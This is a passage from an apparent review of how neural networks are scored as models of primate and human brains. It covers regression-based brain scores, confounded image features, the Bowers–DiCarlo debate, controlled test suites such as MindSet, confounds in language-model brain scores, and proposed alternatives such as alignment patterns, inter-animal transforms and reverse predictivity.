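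Han and colleagues used six networks: the convolutional AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers. They used each network in turn as a stand-in for the brain, treating 3,000 units from one of its layers as recording sites and using the 3,200 images from Brain-Score's IT benchmark. They then scored all six candidates by linear regression. The candidate with the same architecture as the stand-in was a copy trained from a different random start, except for MLP-Mixer, where the copy had identical weights.

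These conditions were far easier than those of a real experiment. The stand-in's responses contained no noise, the right answer was always among the candidates, and 3,000 units is many more than the few hundred sites available from a monkey. The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a different one did so at several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S scored highest for some layers of ResNet18. A neuroscientist who trusted that result would wrongly conclude that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks.

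With centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure closely related to RSA, the right architecture had the highest score for the stand-ins tested, though some other architectures came close. Identification was generally more reliable when the researchers used all of a layer's units.

In practice, no candidate will match the brain in every detail, and neuroscientists usually ask broader questions, such as whether the brain does something more like convolution or attention, the core operation in transformers. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, excluding the stand-in's exact architecture from the candidates. Scores within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped at most layers. When the stand-in was ResNet34, a convolutional network, regression found no significant difference between the groups at six layers. A study that tested only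 one or two networks of each kind could easily have picked the wrong group.

AlexNet predicts the macaque recordings as well as it predicts another AlexNet, or slightly better. The same holds for other networks in the test. A moderate score on the brain is therefore poor evidence that a network has the wrong architecture, since a network with the right one may score no better. Han and colleagues suggest that regression scores may already reveal nearly all they can about design.

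Han and colleagues also offer an optimistic reading: the method identifies the right network reasonably often, and more natural images and more recorded neurons should help. This is less reassuring because scores on real brains are close together. Among the networks they tested on Brain-Score, the standard deviation was only 0.016 for IT. The nine networks in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* also predicted human IT well after training and fitting. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that networks that predict neurons accurately still vary dramatically in how well researchers can use them to generate images that control those neurons.

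### Changing the score while keeping the outputs

Optimising a score is a more direct way to find out what it guarantees. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* did this with synthetic data, adjusting it to become more similar to recordings from five primate experiments. The paper found that data can have a high similarity score without encoding task-relevant variables in the way the neurons do.

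In September 2026, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to working vision networks. They wanted to know how far a network's IT score could move while its answers stayed nearly the same. A trained network has millions of weights, and many combinations of small changes to them barely affect its outputs. To find such combinations, the researchers measured how far the outputs had drifted from the original:

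$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ is the altered set, and *f*(*x*) is the network's output for image *x*, before it settles on an answer. The drift is zero at the start. How quickly it grows in each direction depends on its curvature λ, so a direction with almost no curvature is one in which the weights can change without much effect on the outputs. Huang and colleagues then repeated three steps:

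1. They calculated which change to the weights would raise or lower the predictions of IT, and multiplied its component in each direction by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where μ is a threshold they set. A flat direction keeps nearly all of its component, and one with a curvature of 99μ keeps 1 per cent.
2. They moved the weights slightly in the resulting direction.
3. They adjusted the weights to bring the outputs back towards the original ones.

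Brain-Score's regression is unsuitable for the calculation in step 1, so the researchers used a simpler substitute as a guide. The substitute compresses the activations to 64 components, fits a regression on half the images and tests it on the other half. The researchers used the official procedure only to score the results.

They steered the network that led Brain-Score's neural ranking, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, and a smaller transformer that scored lowest of the networks they compared. For each network, they produced one version with a higher score and one with a lower score.

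| Comparison | Lowest IT score | Highest IT score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked transformer, images and sites used for steering | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
| Top-ranked transformer, unseen images and sites | | | 0.039 |
| Smaller transformer, held-out images | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |
| Seven different architectures | | | about 0.074 |

These scores are unsquared. Squaring them shows that the two versions of the top-ranked network explain about 38 and 52 per cent of the variance. Yet each steered network's top prediction matched the original's on at least 94 per cent of images. The scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed, so the steering had not simply made the activations easier or harder to predict from in general.

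The experiment shows that two networks with the same architecture and training data, and almost the same answers, can differ in IT score by as much as the seven architectures differ from one another. A gap of a few hundredths between a transformer and a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that either design is closer to the brain's.

The larger range partly reflects overfitting. The steering used recorded responses to particular images at particular sites, and about three-fifths of the range disappeared on images and sites not used for steering. The remaining 0.039 is about half the spread across architectures, although the comparison is rough because that spread doesn't come from the unseen data alone. The 0.039 is also a real difference in how well the two versions predict IT. The raised version may even be a slightly better model of IT, so the experiment doesn't show that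 the score is meaningless.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a score depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions training happened to reach. They showed that such solutions exist close to a trained network, but not that ordinary training reaches them at random. In another experiment, they steered a transformer to make its activations as different as possible from the original's. Its weights changed by only 1.3 per cent and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent, but its activations became less like the original's than those of an untrained network. The activations of separately trained networks were much closer to the original's, so ordinary training may produce a narrower range of IT scores than deliberate steering. Retraining one architecture many times from different random starts, and scoring every copy, would measure how much of a typical gap between scores is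 due to chance.

No one has shown that a team gamed the leaderboard in this way. Huang and colleagues altered the top-ranked network themselves, so their results are not evidence that its developers tuned it to the recordings. But a team could try, because the IT recordings used here are public. Private recordings from other sites and with other images would remove much of the advantage, though probably not all, because part of the difference carried over to data that the steering had not used.

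## Which features of the stimuli earn the score

Private recordings and a stricter mapping would not fix a problem with the pictures themselves. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape, texture and background vary together. Bananas, for example, are curved, smooth and yellow, and often appear in kitchens. Because these properties are confounded, a network that responds only to texture can predict neurons that respond only to shape.

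Suppose an IT site responds only to how elongated an object is, and a network has a single unit that responds only to how smooth it is. If elongation and smoothness have a correlation of 0.8 across photographs, the network's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the site's responses and explain 64 per cent of their variance. The network does equally well on new photographs from the same source. This score doesn't come from a flexible mapping, since the mapping has only one unit and one weight. The score drops to zero only on pictures in which elongation and smoothness vary independently.

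### The background swap

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran such a test on Brain-Score's data. (A DNN is a deep neural network.) The IT benchmark's pictures have random backgrounds, so a network can't use the background to identify the object. But the regression can still use the background to predict the recordings, because the network was given the same pictures as the monkey.

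Some of the pictures show the same object in the same standard pose on different backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers fitted Brain-Score's regression to all the pictures in other poses and half of those in the standard pose, which left 168 pairs of images for testing. In the control condition, the network received the picture the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received a picture of the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background, and the regression still had to predict the monkey's response to the original. The swap cut the predicted variance by more than half for all four networks tested.

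Much of the score on these pictures therefore came from something other than the object. This is a serious problem for using the benchmark to measure core object recognition, the ability to recognise objects quickly despite changes in pose, context and lighting. The remaining predictions may not depend on shape either, because each object kept its surface texture when the background changed.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the networks and IT work differently. If IT neurons respond to backgrounds, an exact copy of the monkey's IT would also have done worse in the swap condition, because it would have been responding to a background the monkey never saw. A useful comparison would predict each site's response to an object on one background from its response to the same object on another. The size of the drop may also be specific to these pictures. Every object was in its standard pose,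 so the objects varied less than in the full benchmark and the backgrounds probably counted for more.

### The dispute in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

The swap experiment followed a wider debate in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which began with a 2023 article by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* distinguished two ways to test a model. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers measure how well the model predicts responses to a varied set of images. In a controlled experiment, they change one property of the images and check whether the change affects the model in the same way it affects people.

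Bowers and colleagues argued that only controlled experiments can show why a prediction succeeds. They pointed out that a digital clock perfectly predicts a mechanical one, though the two share no mechanism. They also objected that Brain-Score discards controls that experimenters had built in. The IT recordings came from pictures that varied systematically in size, position and orientation, but each network receives one score for all of them. Each network also receives a single score on the behavioural data from Geirhos and colleagues, who had compared photographs with line drawings, among other conditions, to find out what networks rely on. Bowers and colleagues concluded that networks account for almost no findings from psychology when tested on controlled experiments.

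Several of Brain-Score's founders replied in *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023). They complained that the critics disputed the leading models without offering alternatives, avoided public benchmarks and favoured a "fragmented, phenomenon-specific modeling approach". They considered this unconstructive, and said the Brain-Score community was already adding new comparisons between models and people. One was a controlled experiment on shape by Baker and Elder, and DiCarlo and colleagues reported that some networks came within the noise ceiling of its human data.

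Other commentators defended prediction on different grounds. Love and Mok dismissed many laboratory effects as "cognitive science trivia". Summerfield and Thompson observed that a psychological model of crowding, the difficulty of identifying an object among close neighbours, typically can't explain how the brain fills in missing parts of an image. Golan and colleagues wanted models that could account for both controlled experiments and large sets of natural images.

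Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that DiCarlo and colleagues had not addressed confounding at all. They denied opposing open comparison, and were building their own public test suite, MindSet. In response to the criticism that psychological models are narrow, they said that current networks explained neither crowding nor filling in. They were also surprised by the claim about Baker and Elder's experiment, because Baker and Elder had tested four networks, including CORnet, and reported that none captured the human results.

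The two sides also disagreed about what qualifies as a model. Brain-Score requires models to take images as input, but Bowers and colleagues called the ability to identify photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". Their alternatives included JIM, a 1992 network that recognises simple line drawings from their parts and the relations between them. JIM accounts for people's sensitivity to those relations, but it can't process photographs, so it can't get a respectable brain score.

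DiCarlo and colleagues had a point that no rival to neural networks could both recognise photographs and predict recordings as well. This supports using networks for prediction, but it doesn't answer the objection about confounds, because the best available predictor may still rely on the wrong features. But the critics' claim that networks explain almost nothing was too strong, since they acknowledged a few successes themselves, including networks that reproduce people's errors in judging how glossy a surface is.

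### The controlled experiments that Brain-Score added

DiCarlo and colleagues were right that a shared platform could include controlled experiments. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) presents the critics' test suite, and its March 2026 version lists two additions to Brain-Score, Baker2022 and BMD2024, which together include three of MindSet's 30 experiments. Baker2022 is evidently the planned Baker and Elder test, which flips the top half of a silhouette from left to right. The flip leaves most of the local outline intact but disrupts the overall shape. This makes the object much harder for people to recognise but typically has little effect on networks.

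Besides new pictures, Bowers and colleagues wanted Brain-Score to measure whether a manipulation affects a network as it affects people, instead of ranking networks by overall accuracy. Suppose people recognise 90 per cent of intact silhouettes and 50 per cent of flipped ones, and a network recognises 70 per cent of each. Both average 70 per cent, so a benchmark that compared only the averages would give the network a perfect score, even though flipping the silhouettes doesn't affect its accuracy. Dujmović and colleagues make the same type of objection to Brain-Score's Gestalt benchmark.

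Brain-Score's 2024 competition for new benchmarks also rewarded entrants for finding failures whether or not they isolated the cause, because it offered the prizes to the benchmarks with the lowest average score across all models.

Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of MindSet's experiments. The networks included the two that then led Brain-Score's neural and behavioural rankings.

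| Experiment | Human result | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden shapes | People see the shape as complete | Similar to people |
| Changes that survive a change of viewpoint, such as straight to curved | People notice these more than changes in the degree of curvature | Similar to people |
| Jastrow illusion | The lower of two identical arcs looks longer | Most showed it, though some size estimates were about ten times too large |
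| Ebbinghaus illusion | A circle looks larger among small circles | Mixed |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Fins at the ends of a line change its apparent length | Mostly absent |
| Relations between parts | People notice a changed relation more than a simple shift in position | Absent |
| Three sets of altered images, recognisable by shape | Over 90 per cent correct | Well short of people |

A high brain score evidently doesn't guarantee human-like results on these tests, but the failures are not uniform. The method also favored the models, since Biscione and colleagues reported the layer with the largest difference between conditions. Some of the similarities to human results broke down in more detailed analyses. Biscione and colleagues describe the tests as a demonstration of the toolbox and expect that researchers could build networks that pass many of them.

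MindSet doesn't provide a table of human data for each experiment because Biscione and colleagues were concerned that modellers would compete to fit one dataset when they should be designing several experiments on the same phenomenon. Leaving out the tables makes the suite harder to game, but modellers lose the single comparable score that made Brain-Score useful to them.

### Do more accurate networks use less human features?

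Linsley and Serre (2023), two vision scientists at Brown University, found that networks do not rely less on the wrong features as they get better at recognising objects. Their contribution to the 2023 exchange, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, describes an online game called ClickMe, in which people highlight the parts of a picture that identify the object. The game supplied maps of these parts for about a quarter of ImageNet. People marked animals' faces and cars' wheels and headlights, while one vision transformer recognised a hare partly by the grass around it.

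The researchers made comparable maps for networks by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's decision. They then correlated the human and network maps for each image. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images matched best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. The match fell steeply among networks more accurate than this one.

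Linsley and colleagues also found that IT scores on Brain-Score rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70 per cent, then declined. Because networks of unknown origin might have distorted this pattern, they repeated the comparison with several hundred standard networks from a public library and a different set of IT recordings. Of these, 111 classified images about as accurately as people, and four did better. The networks' predictions of IT again improved with accuracy up to a point, then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, predicted IT no better than a small network designed for mobile phones in 2019.

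This seems to conflict with the 2026 scaling study, in which more accurate networks predicted every brain area better on average. The difference probably arises because Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, while the scaling study correlated accuracy with brain scores across all its networks. The best brain score can fall even if the average rises. The Brain-Score peak also depends on a network built to improve neural predictivity, which few developers of highly accurate classifiers aim to do. The safer conclusion is that the gains from accuracy run out, as the scaling study also found.

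The pixel-sensitivity maps provide more direct evidence about features than the brain scores do, but they are the output of an interpretability method and may not show everything a network uses. Adversarial training also changes a network's sensitivity to small changes in pixels, which might make its map look more human without making its strategy equally human.

A training experiment by Linsley and colleagues strengthens the case. They used a method called harmonization, which trains a network to classify images while keeping its feature-importance map close to the human one. Harmonized networks had more human-like maps and also predicted IT significantly better, although the training used no neural recordings. So the features a network uses do affect its brain score, and its architecture does not force it to use non-human strategies. Linsley and Serre therefore disagree with Bowers and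 colleagues about the remedy, putting more hope in better training data and objectives than in a new class of model.

### A test of texture

A good score for recognising objects might still carry over to other functions of the ventral stream, such as perceiving texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 convolutional networks and 5,640 pictures of textures, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as striped, woven and blotchy.

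For each picture and layer, the researchers calculated how strongly pairs of features occurred together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

Here *F*ᵢₘ is the response of feature *i* at position *m*. Summing over positions keeps the combinations of features but discards their locations, which suits textures because a striped cloth looks striped wherever each stripe falls. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pictures into 47 groups by these values alone. Closer agreement between these groups and the human classes meant that the network's features contained more texture information. Agreement was measured as mutual information, which could reach about 5.5 bits, but no network exceeded about 2.7.

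The networks' agreement with the human classes did not correlate significantly with any of seven Brain-Score measures. The correlations were −0.13 for the overall score, −0.17 for the neural score and −0.10 for IT. de Paolis and colleagues conclude that measures of how well a network models object recognition are very poor indicators of how well it models texture perception.

With only 12 networks, the evidence is weak. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, and the 95 per cent interval for the neural score's correlation runs from roughly −0.68 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. Some of the Brain-Score values also look odd. ResNet-50 scored 0.395 for V4, but the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.012. Such a gap within one family may reflect a fault in the scoring or the choice of layer, and two or three faulty values out of 12 could easily hide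 a relationship. The low agreement could also come from the method of combining features, since the networks may contain texture information that this method discards.

### Sentence length and slow drift in language scores

Comparisons between language models and brains have similar confounds. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that some transformer models predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variance in people's responses to written sentences. Bowers and colleagues pointed out that this variance was only 4 to 10 per cent of the total in three of the four datasets. The models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses better than activity inside them. This suggests that their predictions relied on something less specific than language processing.

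Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed three of these datasets and identified some of what produced the models' scores. The first problem was how earlier studies had split the data. Brain signals drift slowly, so measurements taken close together in time resemble one another. If researchers assign measurements to the training and test sets at random, most test items will have been measured close in time to a training item.

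Suppose successive measurements correlate at 0.8, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step. Copying the value of an adjacent training item then predicts a test item with a correlation of 0.8, whatever the person was reading. If the researchers instead hold out a continuous stretch, and the nearest training item is 20 steps away, the correlation is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues found that, with shuffled splits, a trivial feature that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models and accounted for most of the variance the models had explained.

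They therefore switched to continuous stretches and concentrated on an fMRI dataset in which people read short passages. Untrained language models explained nothing in this dataset beyond the length of each sentence and its position in the passage, although some researchers had taken their surprisingly high scores as a sign that the transformer architecture is naturally brain-like. For trained models, most of the score came from sentence length, position and static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Word senses and sentence structure added a little more.

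Static embeddings carry information about meaning, so this part of the score may well concern language. But a table of word vectors does nearly as well as a large language model, so the score gives little reason to think that the brain works like a large language model. The problem with shuffled splits is avoidable. The 2025 Algonauts contest, for example, withheld a whole season and whole films from training.

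In May 2026, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter rules to three other datasets, two with electrodes in or on the brain and one with MEG. The framework, called L-PACT, requires a model to pass four tests:

- Its features must predict held-out recordings better than both simple baselines and deliberately spoiled features, such as random numbers with the same drift or the model's own features shifted in time.
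- Its pattern of matches across brain measurements must resemble the pattern between brains.
- Removing a proposed mechanism from its features must harm the predictions which that mechanism should support.
- Its results must hold up when compared with the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. Of 414 prediction comparisons, 196 beat the simple baseline, but none of those beat the best of the spoiled features. The raw similarity between model and brain was positive in 1,224 of 2,304 pattern comparisons, but again a control did at least as well.

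Jia also checked whether the tests could be passed. A simulation with a known signal passed all four. For one electrode dataset, when recordings from one run replaced the language model, they passed the pattern test in all nine summaries. For the other, when recordings from one person were used to model another person's, they passed it in none of the nine, so a language model's failure on that dataset tells us little.

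A more basic limitation of the prediction results is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive raw correlation between predicted and recorded responses. In most cases, then, there was no successful prediction for a confound to explain, and in many of the 196 apparent improvements the model's features must only have done less badly than the baseline. Jia's study gives good reasons to require spoiled features as controls, but Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that confounds produced published scores, because the scores they started from were high.

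## Tests that one-way prediction leaves out

Even without confounds, prediction scores may fail to distinguish one network from another. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues compared 47 vision networks on fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. They scored each network in 19 visual areas, using linear regression and RSA. The V-JEPA 2 family of video networks came first overall on both measures. The other leaders included two CLIP networks, one convolutional and one a transformer, and VGGT, a transformer that estimates a scene's three-dimensional structure. These networks differ in architecture, training data and objective.

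The researchers resampled the ten viewers many times to calculate a 95 per cent interval for the leader's average score. They counted any network whose average fell inside that interval as tied with the leader, and most areas had several such networks. This rule is generous because some viewers are easier to predict than others, and that variation widens the interval even though it affects every network alike. Comparing two networks viewer by viewer would remove the variation and might break some of the ties.

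Höfling and colleagues also used one viewer's brain responses to predict another's. Under linear regression, the best networks matched or beat this brain-to-brain score in almost every area, so a better network could gain little on the benchmark. There was more room for improvement under RSA, where the top V-JEPA 2 network reached 86 per cent of the brain-to-brain level in V6, a motion-sensitive area, but only 30 per cent in the fusiform face complex.

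A network can predict one person's brain responses better than another person's brain does, partly because scans are noisy. Suppose that two people's true responses correlate at 0.8, and that each recording correlates at 0.7 with that person's true responses. The two recordings then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.39. A network that correlates at only 0.6 with the true responses scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, because its own activations contain no noise. Averaging the other nine viewers before predicting the tenth removes much of the brain's disadvantage. This produced a substantially higher reference score, which Höfling and colleagues suggest may be a more meaningful target.

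### Patterns across areas

Their remedy for the ties is to look at how a network scores in all the areas at once. A real area resembles some areas of another person's brain more than others. Its list of 19 similarity scores, one for each area, is its alignment pattern. A network layer that stands in for V4 should produce roughly the same list as a real V4. Here is an invented example with four areas:

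| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
| Network A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Network B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.44 |

Both networks score 0.8 on V4, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But network B, unlike a real V4, predicts everything about equally well.

In the recordings, the patterns were very consistent from person to person and differed clearly between areas. For six of the 19 areas, they also resembled the brain's physical wiring, as measured in 1,065 other people, more closely than expected by chance. No network reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. The networks with the highest scores often matched the patterns poorly, and the V-JEPA 2 networks did badly in most areas. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be among the leaders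 on both score and pattern, few remained for most areas.

The pattern would be a poor target by itself because the correlation ignores the overall level. A network with a tenth of the right similarity everywhere would still have a perfect pattern. Requiring a high score as well fixes this. A modeller could also improve a pattern by deleting features that predict the wrong areas, though this might be a real improvement, since the layer is supposed to model an area that lacks those features. The method also needs patterns that are stable across people, which one of the language datasets Jia analysed apparently lacked.

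### Dimensions within one area

Two networks can also earn the same score in one area by predicting different parts of its activity. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined this with fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. They split each person's repeats into two halves and predicted one half from the other, over many different splits. The dimensions of the response that these predictions recovered consistently became the reference. The researchers then predicted the same responses from a network, or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each reference dimension the predictions contained:

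$$\text{coverage} = \lVert Q^{\top}u \rVert^2$$

Here *u* is a reference dimension, and the columns of *Q* are the directions along which the predictions vary. Coverage is 1 if *u* lies in their span and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. The list of coverages is the source's recovery profile.

Three dimensions accounted for 89 per cent of the reference's weight on average. Other people's brains covered 96 per cent of the leading dimension and, weighted by importance, 87 per cent of the first ten. In 29 comparisons between a trained network and an untrained one of the same architecture, prediction accuracies were within 0.01 of each other, but the trained networks' coverage was 0.15 higher on average. In 23 of the 29, the coverage gap was larger than in at least nine in ten equally accurate pairs of human brains, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23. An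 untrained network can therefore match a trained one's prediction accuracy while missing dimensions that human brains share.

Coverage would be easy to inflate if it were the only score, because predictions that vary in every direction have a coverage of 1 however inaccurate they are. Nakamura and colleagues guard against this by using separate images to choose the number of directions, and the gap remained when they fixed the number at two or three. They recommend reporting coverage alongside accuracy. Their evidence comes only from V1 to V4, so it doesn't yet show whether IT scores miss the same differences.

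### As close as one brain to another

Alan Turing's original test considered only behaviour, and a machine passed if nobody could distinguish its behaviour from a person's. The 2025 position paper *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, by Feather, Khosla and colleagues, proposes testing internal activity as well. A model would pass if it differed from each brain no more than brains differ from one another, in both behaviour and neural responses.

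The researcher chooses a measure of distance, calculates it for every pair of animals and for the model paired with each animal, and compares the two sets:

$$\Delta_{\text{animal}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

*X*ᵢ denotes the responses of animal *i*, *X*ₘ the responses of the model, and *M* the noise-corrected distance. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

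This definition favours the model when there are few animals, because differences are rarely significant in a small experiment. Two monkeys give two animal-to-animal distances, one in each direction, and two model-to-animal distances. Even if both of the model's distances are larger, a rank test gives a one-sided probability of 1 in 6, well above the usual threshold of 1 in 20, so the model could fail only on the second condition.

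By this measure, some popular benchmarks leave models little room to improve. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between animals on the macaque IT recordings used for MajajHong2015, and a similar level on human fMRI responses to natural images. They conclude that researchers should move to other datasets for primate vision. Models fall much further short in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, where the task involves predicting physical events, and in human hearing. But reaching the level of another animal doesn't guarantee that a model has the right parts, as the grid-cell networks showed.

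Feather and colleagues consider the background swap by Malhotra and Bowers misleading because it lacked a comparison between animals. They also respond to the objection that any such test will stop being informative once researchers optimize for it (Goodhart's law). They argue that the test isn't tied to one measure, and that brain scores have plateaued or even declined, which one wouldn't expect if researchers had been gaming them. The trend in scores is reasonable evidence that researchers had not been gaming them, but it doesn't show that the scores are hard to game. Huang and colleagues later deliberately shifted one score while barely changing the network's answers.

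The freedom to choose a measure is also a weakness, because a modeller can choose one that the model passes. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* gives an idea of how much the choice matters. It reports the score at which synthetic data carried nearly as much information about a task as neurons recorded from monkey prefrontal cortex did. Across six measures, that score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1. Some measures were also stricter than others. On one dataset, a high score on angular Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections of the activity, guaranteed a high score on CKA, but not the reverse. Committing to a strict measure before testing would remove most of the modeller's freedom to pick a favourable one.

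### The mapping that animals need

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, proposes comparing models with animals using only the inter-animal transform class, which is the smallest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. For example, if predicting one mouse's responses from another's required only a one-to-one pairing of neurons, a model that needed a full regression to predict a mouse's responses would fail.

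Thobani and colleagues first looked for this class in a simulated population: copies of one network, trained from different random starts. Linear regression predicted one copy from another only moderately well in the middle layers, although the copies had the same design. The cause was the fixed function that each unit applies to its total input. Before that step, the copies were close to linearly related. The researchers therefore undid the function, fitted a linear mapping and applied the function again:

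$$\hat{y} = \sigma\!\left(B\,\sigma^{-1}(x)\right)$$

Here *x* is one copy's activations, *ŷ* is the prediction for the other copy, *B* is the fitted linear mapping and σ is the units' function. This method predicted substantially better than plain regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did hardly any better, so the method was probably close to the best possible.

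The researchers also checked whether each mapping could tell a network's layers apart. A good mapping should show that the same layer is similar across two copies of a network and that different layers are dissimilar. Pairing individual units did poorly because it missed much of the similarity between matching layers. The seven-layer mapping did slightly better than plain regression, but worse than the mapping that undoes the units' function, because it made different layers look more alike. The poor result for pairing units shows that a stricter mapping doesn't always give a harder test of a model.

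In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the same mapping likewise predicted better than linear regression. But ordinary linear regression, the mapping that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, did best in human fMRI recordings, perhaps because each voxel pools too many neurons for the function's effect to show.

Since the transforms must work from any animal to any other, a model must be predictable from the brain as well as predict it. Thobani and colleagues tested both directions on topographic networks, which learn to place units with similar responses near one another on a simulated sheet of cortex. Regression from network to brain barely distinguished these from ordinary networks, but regression from brain to network separated them strongly. Networks with a moderate degree of topography scored best in that direction, which agrees with earlier evidence from the layout of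 visual cortex.

This approach makes it harder to raise a score by making the mapping more flexible, because researchers choose the mapping beforehand by comparing animals with each other. So far, they have tried only a handful of candidates, and a better one could change which models pass.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Muzellec and Kar's *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, made prediction from brain to model a separate test. They recorded from neurons in macaque IT and used the responses to predict the activations of individual network units. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against natural backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic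 variations.

Networks that predicted IT well, explaining about 50 per cent of the variance, often contained units that the IT neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the results were similar in both directions.

The earlier example, in which a regression cancels brightness to recover an object's size, shows how such an asymmetry can arise. The two units together predict the IT site perfectly, but in reverse, size explains only 1 per cent of one unit's variance and none of the other's, an average of 0.5 per cent. The reverse score is low because it includes all the variance in the network that the forward regression could cancel.

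Brain-Score merged a version of the test into its code on 2 March 2026, using the MajajHong2015 recordings. The neural recordings are the predictors in this test, so the noise is in the predictors rather than in the responses being predicted, and the ceiling is based on how consistently the neurons respond. In *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark*, the GitHub contributor S4b1n3 (2026) reported a score of 0.10 for AlexNet and a ceiling of 0.88.

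A low reverse score could result from limited sampling. Electrodes record a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT, so a model unit that seems to have no counterpart in the brain may match neurons that nobody recorded. Monkeys predict each other about equally well in both directions, which rules out a regression that works better in one direction. This symmetry is weaker evidence about sampling, because two similar-sized samples from similar brains should predict each other about equally well even if both miss a great deal. Thobani and colleagues list the effect of recording few neurons as a question for future work.

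Behaviour provides better evidence that the test detects something real. Muzellec and Kar separated the model units that IT neurons can predict ("common" units) from those they cannot ("unique" units). The common units were more closely related to behaviour, and their match with the brain also held in another species. The regression that sorted the units did not use behavioural data, so the link to behaviour is a fairly independent check.

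The reverse score alone would still be a bad target. A network whose units all carried one signal, such as whether the object is an animal, would be easy to predict from IT and nearly useless for predicting it. Muzellec and Kar therefore also combined the two directions into a single score:

$$\text{two-way score} = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

*F* is the share of variance in brain activity that the network's activity predicts, and *R* is the share of variance in the network's activity that brain activity predicts. This is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either value is low.

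### Raising the two-way score

By August 2026 a team at the University of Toronto had shown how to raise it. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same photograph. They added a penalty that controlled how the variance of one layer's activity was spread over its principal components. If the variance of component *i* falls off roughly as

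$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

then a larger α concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. The training used no brain data. Afterwards the researchers scored the same layer in both directions on the recordings from 168 IT sites.

| | Ordinary training | Largest α |
|---|---|---|
| Brain to network | 12% | 29% |
| Two-way score | 20% | 31% |
| Network to brain, worked out from the two rows above | about 60% | about 33% |

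The rise from 20 to 31 per cent is the 55 per cent relative improvement that Kostousov and colleagues report. They describe the loss in the usual direction as modest, but their rounded figures imply that it was large. Because of rounding, the starting value of 60 per cent could have been as low as about 44. Even then, the network lost at least a fifth of its ability to predict IT.

When *F* is 60 and *R* is 12, a small gain in *R* raises the two-way score by (60/12)² = 25 times as much as an equal gain in *F*. A modeller could therefore raise the score by giving up a good deal of forward prediction for a little more reverse prediction.

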